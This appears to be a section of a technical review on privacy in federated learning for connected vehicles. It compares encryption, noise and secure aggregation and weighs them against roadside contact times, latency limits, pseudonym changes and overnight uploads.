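*Secure Distributed Learning for CAVs* (Najjar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested homomorphic encryption alone as a defence against image reconstruction in connected vehicles. Three simulated participants trained four image models for 50 rounds, encrypting none, 10%, 50% or all of the values. Each participant had a similar mixture of CIFAR-10 photographs, whereas vehicles on different roads would collect different mixtures of images.

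With everything encrypted, accuracy stayed nearly the same for three of the models but dropped noticeably for the fourth, MobileNetV1. Najjar and colleagues attribute the drop to the extra computation, but slower computation does not make a model less accurate. Rounding errors or differences between runs are more likely causes. Overall, the result supports their claim that encryption reduces accuracy less than noise does, as do the 95.8% and 80.0% figures from the driver-monitoring test.

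The evidence on protection is much weaker. The study does not report how well reconstruction worked against encrypted updates, and it scores training time only relative to the fastest and slowest runs. Its results therefore cannot show how much leakage a carmaker would prevent for a given delay.

The server in this design also decrypts the combined update with the secret key. If that key also decrypts individual updates, the design protects drivers from outsiders but not from a curious server, which is one of the attackers it is meant to stop. Encrypting only the largest values leaves the rest readable, and very few numbers can be enough to reveal a position.

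### The protections compared

| Protection | Guards against | Does it survive collusion? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures and link encryption | Outsiders who read or alter updates | No, the receiver can pass updates on | 2,420 bytes per signature in the routing simulation |
| Central noise | People who see only the finished model | Yes among vehicles, but not if the server colludes | Least noise for a given budget, but drivers must trust the server |
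| Local noise | Anyone who receives the update | Yes, if nobody else knows the noise | Trips of 188 s instead of 112 s in the routing simulation |
| Distributed noise with secure aggregation | Server and other participants | Yes, if the honest vehicles' shares are large enough | 29% more noise to allow for four colluders among ten vehicles |
| Secure aggregation alone | Server that wants single updates | Up to a set number of colluders, if at least two honest updates remain | Extra messages, and poisoning is harder to detect |
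| Homomorphic encryption, key held by the server | Outsiders | No | Slower training and larger messages |
| Homomorphic encryption, key shared by vehicles | Server without the key | No, one vehicle is enough | About three to four times the running time in the driver-monitoring test |
| Homomorphic encryption, separate keys | Server that follows the protocol | Yes, if at least two vehicles are honest | A reply from every vehicle before decryption |
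| Noise and selective encryption in driver monitoring | Outsiders, and possibly the server | The noise remains, but with a budget of 49, and the encryption may fail | About 25 times the running time and 12 percentage points of accuracy |

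## Why short contacts and deadlines make privacy harder to protect

Protecting a model update requires extra computation or extra messages, and a moving car may have little time for either. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) write in *A Data Sharing Scheme Based on Federated Learning in IoV* that vehicles need to share data with low latency (short delays), which makes it hard to add privacy protection without slowing the sharing. But "low latency" can refer to very different limits. A safety message must arrive within milliseconds, while a model update must arrive before the car leaves radio range or the round closes, which may be seconds or hours away.

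### Milliseconds for safety messages

The European standards body ETSI publishes limits for safety messages. ETSI's *5G; Service requirements for enhanced V2X scenarios* (2026) sets the longest acceptable delay between sending a message and receiving it:

| Message | Maximum delay | Distance a car covers at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency alignment of vehicles' paths | 3 ms | 8 cm |
| Remote driving | 5 ms | 14 cm |
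| Cooperative collision avoidance | 10 ms | 28 cm |
| Sharing driving data with a roadside unit | 100 ms | 2.8 m |

These are design targets for 5G networks, not measurements. The messages are small, at 2,000 bytes for collision avoidance and 12,000 bytes for a coordinated lane change between highly automated cars.

ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Facilities Layer; Cooperative Awareness Service; Release 2* (2026) requires a car to broadcast its position and speed between one and ten times a second, depending on how it is moving and how busy the radio channel is. The car has less than 50 milliseconds to generate each message, so any privacy protection for these messages has to be very fast.

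Training does not have to meet these limits, because a car brakes using the model it already has. However, training uploads can delay safety messages if both share a radio channel. A roadside unit must be able to communicate with up to 200 vehicles, and a system that gives safety messages priority has to slow uploads when the channel is busy.

### A contact of 18 seconds

Suppose a roadside unit covers 500 metres of motorway. A car at 100 km/h travels 27.8 metres a second, so it stays in range for 18 seconds. If it has a connection of 10 megabits per second to itself, the three road-condition models that Liu and Papadimitratos tested in 2025 would take this long to transfer:

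| Model | Size | Upload | Download and upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 21.32 MB | 17.1 s | 34.1 s |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 12.44 MB | 10.0 s | 19.9 s |
| DeiT-Tiny | 10.54 MB | 8.4 s | 16.9 s |

ResNet-18 barely fits in the available time if the car only uploads. DeiT-Tiny can be both downloaded and uploaded in that time, but this leaves about one second for training and any privacy protection. At 21.32 megabytes, ResNet-18's roughly 11 million parameters take up about two bytes each. Training software commonly uses four, which would double every transfer time in the table.

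The car can download the model at one roadside unit, train on the way and upload at another, though other cars may have changed the shared model by then. Slower traffic also lengthens each contact, since a car at 30 km/h takes a minute to cover the same 500 metres.

One contact is rarely enough for a whole training run. In Liu and Papadimitratos's simulation, each vehicle took part in 12 of the 60 rounds on average. With ResNet-18, that means 24 transfers and about 512 megabytes per vehicle.

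### Measured transfers

Salehi and colleagues simulated 50 cars and one roadside unit, which served one car at a time. A signed upload of their tiny routing model was 113.76 kilobytes at full precision, and the median successful upload took 2.54 seconds, or about 0.36 megabits per second. At that rate, uploading DeiT-Tiny would take almost four minutes and ResNet-18 almost eight. A different radio or transfer protocol could be much faster, but 10 megabits per second may be a generous assumption for a moving car.

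The much smaller one-bit uploads cut the median time to 0.25 seconds and raised the share of transfer attempts that succeeded from 32.5% to 96.3%. Cars could retry after a failure, so 75.7% of full-precision uploads eventually arrived, compared with 99.4% of one-bit uploads.

Once the update is this small, the signature makes a noticeable difference. The team compared three signature schemes designed to resist quantum computers:

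| Signature scheme | Signature size | One-bit upload | Successful attempts | Uploads that eventually arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-512 | about 655 bytes | 6.89 KB | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | 8.65 KB | 97.0% | 99.8% |
| SLH-DSA-SHA2-128f | 17,088 bytes | 23.34 KB | 48.2% | 93.1% |

The team ran each scheme only once in this comparison, so the small difference between Falcon and ML-DSA may be due to chance. The third scheme, whose signature is much larger than the update it protects, halved the success rate. With full-precision updates, about 30% of attempts succeeded whichever signature the cars used.

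The roadside unit also had to send the shared model to the cars, always at full precision. In an average round, only 52% to 56% of the cars received it, and the others could not contribute. Shrinking the uploads therefore raised the number of usable updates per round only from 19.6 to 26.5, out of a possible 50.

These delays are in simulated time and exclude training on board. The available computing times were not measured on car hardware either. Liu and Papadimitratos used an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre processor, and listed delay measurements on embedded hardware as ongoing work. Gül and colleagues timed noise and encryption in a simulation on a single computer. An operator cannot tell from these results whether a car's own computer would finish in time.

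### How the protections use up the contact

Secure aggregation with masks adds little data but requires several rounds of messages. In the protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues, vehicles that have uploaded their updates still have to sign the list of participants and help the server remove the masks. A car that needs 17 of its 18 seconds to upload ResNet-18 has one second left for these steps, and it has to wait for the slowest vehicle in the group.

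Dropouts can then stop the round. Suppose ten vehicles start and the protocol needs at least seven of them to finish. If each has a 75.7% chance of finishing, the delivery rate for full-precision uploads in the routing simulation, and vehicles drop out independently, about one round in five fails. Almost no rounds fail if that chance rises to 99.4%. Cars often leave together when a traffic light changes, which would make failures more common than calculated here.

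Newer protocols do some of the work in advance, when the car has no deadline to meet. In *Standing Firm in 5G* (2025), devices prepare their masks during a one-time set-up, so each training round needs only one exchange. The set-up is slightly more demanding for the device than in two earlier protocols, but each round has less delay. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) also needs only one set-up. In its tests, a user's running time stayed stable regardless of how many others took part or dropped out, while the servers' work grew in proportion to the number of users and the size of the update. A car could do such a set-up overnight if the system knows in advance which vehicles belong to the group.

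A secure aggregation protocol that tolerates dropouts can still expose a participant's update. *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) requires a scheme to produce the correct sum even if all but one participant drop out during the upload. In that case, the sum is the remaining participant's update, so the operator still has to enforce a minimum group size.

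Homomorphic encryption makes the update larger, so sending it takes up more of the contact time. *Balancing Privacy-Quality-Efficiency in Federated Learning through Round-Based Interleaving of Protection Techniques* reports that a configuration with this encryption sent about 6.5 times as much data as another. If the same factor applied to DeiT-Tiny, the upload would grow to 69 megabytes and take 55 seconds, during which the car would drive 1.5 kilometres.

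Noise adds almost nothing to the length of an upload, and the one-bit method makes uploads much shorter. The harm from noise appears over the whole training run. Noise partly cancels when updates are averaged, so it does more harm when fewer cars get their updates through. With 26.5 updates instead of 50, independent noise in the average is about 37% larger. Running more rounds can compensate, but it requires more contacts and weakens the privacy guarantee. By the formula that Akarma and colleagues use, doubling a run from 20 rounds to 40 raises the privacy budget from 31 to 50 at their highest noise level.

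Short contacts also disrupt Salehi and colleagues' paired noise, which cancels only if the updates from both cars in a pair arrive. An update that arrives alone is still usable, but its noise remains. With 53% of the cars contributing in a round, almost half of the received updates would lack their partner if contacts were independent. Compared with perfect communication, trips took 22 seconds longer on average with paired noise and 7 seconds longer with independent noise. The missing partners could explain the difference, but results varied too much between runs to be sure.

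### Waiting for a group

A large group hides each vehicle better, but a roadside unit cannot gather one quickly in light traffic. If a participating car enters the 500-metre zone every six seconds and stays for 18, about three are in range at any moment. The tenth car arrives 54 seconds after the first, which has been gone for 36 seconds by then. For ten to be in range at once, a participating car would have to enter every 1.8 seconds.

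At the deadline, the operator must either close the round with whichever cars are there, which might be one car late at night, or wait for a minimum number and let the model become outdated. Several roadside units can combine their cars into one larger group, but the cars then need a connection that continues after they leave the first unit's range, such as the mobile network.

### Combining updates as they arrive

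Asynchronous aggregation avoids the wait. The server adds each update to the shared model as soon as it arrives, commonly by mixing a small share $a$ of the vehicle's model into the old one:

$$w_{\text{new}} = (1-a)\,w_{\text{old}} + a\,w_k$$

Anyone who has the shared model from just before and just after the update can reverse this calculation:

$$w_k = \frac{w_{\text{new}} - (1-a)\,w_{\text{old}}}{a}$$

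Suppose a parameter rises from 2.0 to 2.1 and $a$ is 0.1. The vehicle's own value was (2.1 − 0.9 × 2.0) / 0.1 = 3.0. The server could always read an unprotected update, but now other cars can work it out too. If one colluding car downloads the model just before the target's update is applied and another downloads it just after, they can recover that update without sending any of their own. Secure aggregation cannot hide an update when there are no others to add to it.

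Timing can also reveal when a car was connected. If the shared model at a particular roadside unit changes at 8.14 a.m., a participating car was probably there shortly before. The server may also give less weight to updates based on an old version of the model. To do this, it needs to know which version each car started from, which shows roughly when that car last downloaded the model.

As a compromise, the server can collect several updates before changing the model. HaghighiFard and Coleri cite a semi-asynchronous design for vehicles that makes communication more efficient when the vehicles differ. If the server collects ten updates and one arrives every six seconds, it changes the model about once a minute. The ten cars need not be in range together, but the server can still read each update unless the cars have agreed on masks beforehand. Collecting updates therefore protects drivers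 from other cars more easily than from the server.

### Radio silence

Safety messages and privacy conflict most directly when a car changes its pseudonym. If the car stays silent for a while after the change, its old and new pseudonyms are harder to link, but nearby cars receive no warnings from it during that time.

ETSI (2025) describes a simulation of a system that warns of collisions at junctions. Cars changed pseudonyms every 120 seconds and then stayed silent for a random 3 to 13 seconds. This gave decent privacy but drastically reduced safety. During that silence, a car at 50 km/h travels 42 to 181 metres and omits up to 130 messages. Other cars can also keep its old identity in their records for a while, as a "ghost vehicle" that is no longer there.

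The simulation study proposed that a car should keep its pseudonym until it has left the junction. This protects other road users but gives up one of the best places to evade tracking, since cars can leave a junction in several directions. ETSI's standards already forbid pseudonym changes in critical situations, such as an imminent collision. Neighbouring cars can also agree to change pseudonyms together, though this works less well in light traffic.

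Staying silent also leaves a car less time for training. A car that is silent for 13 of its 18 seconds in range has five seconds left to upload, which is not enough to send any of the three road-condition models at 10 megabits per second.

Even without a silent period, a pseudonym change can interrupt an upload, because the car must change its network addresses at the same time. If the car then resumes the upload, the receiver can link both pseudonyms to it. Restarting the upload uses up the remaining contact time. It is better to finish the upload before changing pseudonyms. The Car 2 Car Communication Consortium, an industry group, recommends keeping a pseudonym during a trip for at least 800 metres and then a further two to six minutes, so delaying the change by up to 18 seconds would make little difference.

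### What faster designs give up

In the measurements, smaller updates are the most effective response to short contacts and deadlines, but they don't necessarily reveal less, since even a small model can reveal a car's position. Reliable delivery also gives a curious roadside unit more updates to compare, and Salehi and colleagues' attacker inferred where cars started by comparing updates.

A smaller model takes less time to send, but it can take longer to run on the car's computer. EfficientNet-B1 is about 40% smaller than ResNet-18, but in Liu and Papadimitratos's tests it used more memory and took 9.16 milliseconds to process an image, compared with 2.18 for ResNet-18. They did not report training times, which matter more here.

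With partial encryption, a car encrypts some parameters and sends the rest unencrypted. If DeiT-Tiny's encrypted values take up 6.5 times as much space, encrypting a tenth of them gives an upload of about 16 megabytes, which takes 13 seconds instead of 55 and fits within the contact. But it leaves about five million parameters readable, which may still be enough to reveal a position.

Grouping vehicles makes contacts longer because cars travelling in the same direction separate slowly. If the radio in the group's lead car reaches 250 metres and a car beside it drives 5 km/h slower, they stay in range for three minutes, ten times as long as the roadside contact. In HaghighiFard and Coleri's design, the group chooses a new leader if movement or a poor connection makes the current one unsuitable.

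The leader of each group is another driver's car, which reads every member's update, and each change of leader adds a new reader. To form groups, the cars also broadcast their position, speed and direction, and a measure of how similar their models are. That measure could reveal that two cars have collected similar data, perhaps on the same roads. Small groups are also easier for dishonest cars to dominate.

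Uploading while parked removes almost all the time pressure. A car connected overnight can complete every step of secure aggregation and send an encrypted update several times the normal size. Many other cars are parked at the same time, so the server can form large groups. If each round takes five minutes, the cars can finish 60 rounds in five hours. But the data used to train the model can be up to about a day old, or older if a car is away from its usual connection.

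However, the parking place can identify the driver. ETSI's report treats the start and end of a trip as places relevant to an individual, and the consortium's rules are meant to separate them from the middle of the trip. Under those rules, a car changes its pseudonym after a stop only once it has been off for at least ten minutes, then switched on and moved. If it uploads a model update from the driveway before then under its current pseudonym, anyone who recorded its safety messages on the way home may be able to link the update to that journey.

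A separate credential for training would break this link. The home internet address could still identify the household, so the car should connect through a relay that hides the address from the training server. The relay's operator would then know who took part, but encrypting the update can prevent the operator from reading it.

### Which training is urgent

Most vehicle training can wait until the car is parked. A battery ages over months, and a pedestrian detector still works when it is a day old. Such models face a deadline of a few seconds only if they are trained through roadside units, and the operator can avoid that deadline by using another connection or training at another time. Safety messages have to be sent quickly, but that does not justify leaving these model updates unprotected.

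Some training tasks lose value quickly. Liu and Papadimitratos give the example of cars in a city, which might retrain a road-condition model after an abrupt change in the weather. Models that predict traffic or choose routes may need new data within minutes of an accident. A model that detects false safety messages may need an update soon after a new kind of attack appears. ETSI classes digital map updates as unrelated to safety, but they can also be urgent, for example when roadworks begin.

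Even in these cases, cars may not need to retrain a model. If the existing model already recognises ice, a car can send a signed hazard warning within milliseconds so that others can slow down. Retraining is urgent only if the existing model fails under the new conditions. But at one minute per round, the 60 rounds Liu and Papadimitratos simulated would take an hour, and the weather might have changed again by then. Adjusting an existing model could take fewer rounds, but they did not test how many an urgent update would need.

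For the remaining urgent tasks, cars can stay connected through the mobile network after they leave a roadside unit, which also allows participants to come from a wider area. This uses mobile data, and the group is still limited to cars that have encountered the new conditions. If there are too few of them to hide each driver's update, a road operator could train on data from its own gritting lorries and patrol cars. Those vehicles would cover fewer roads, but private drivers would not have to give up their privacy to get an updated model sooner.
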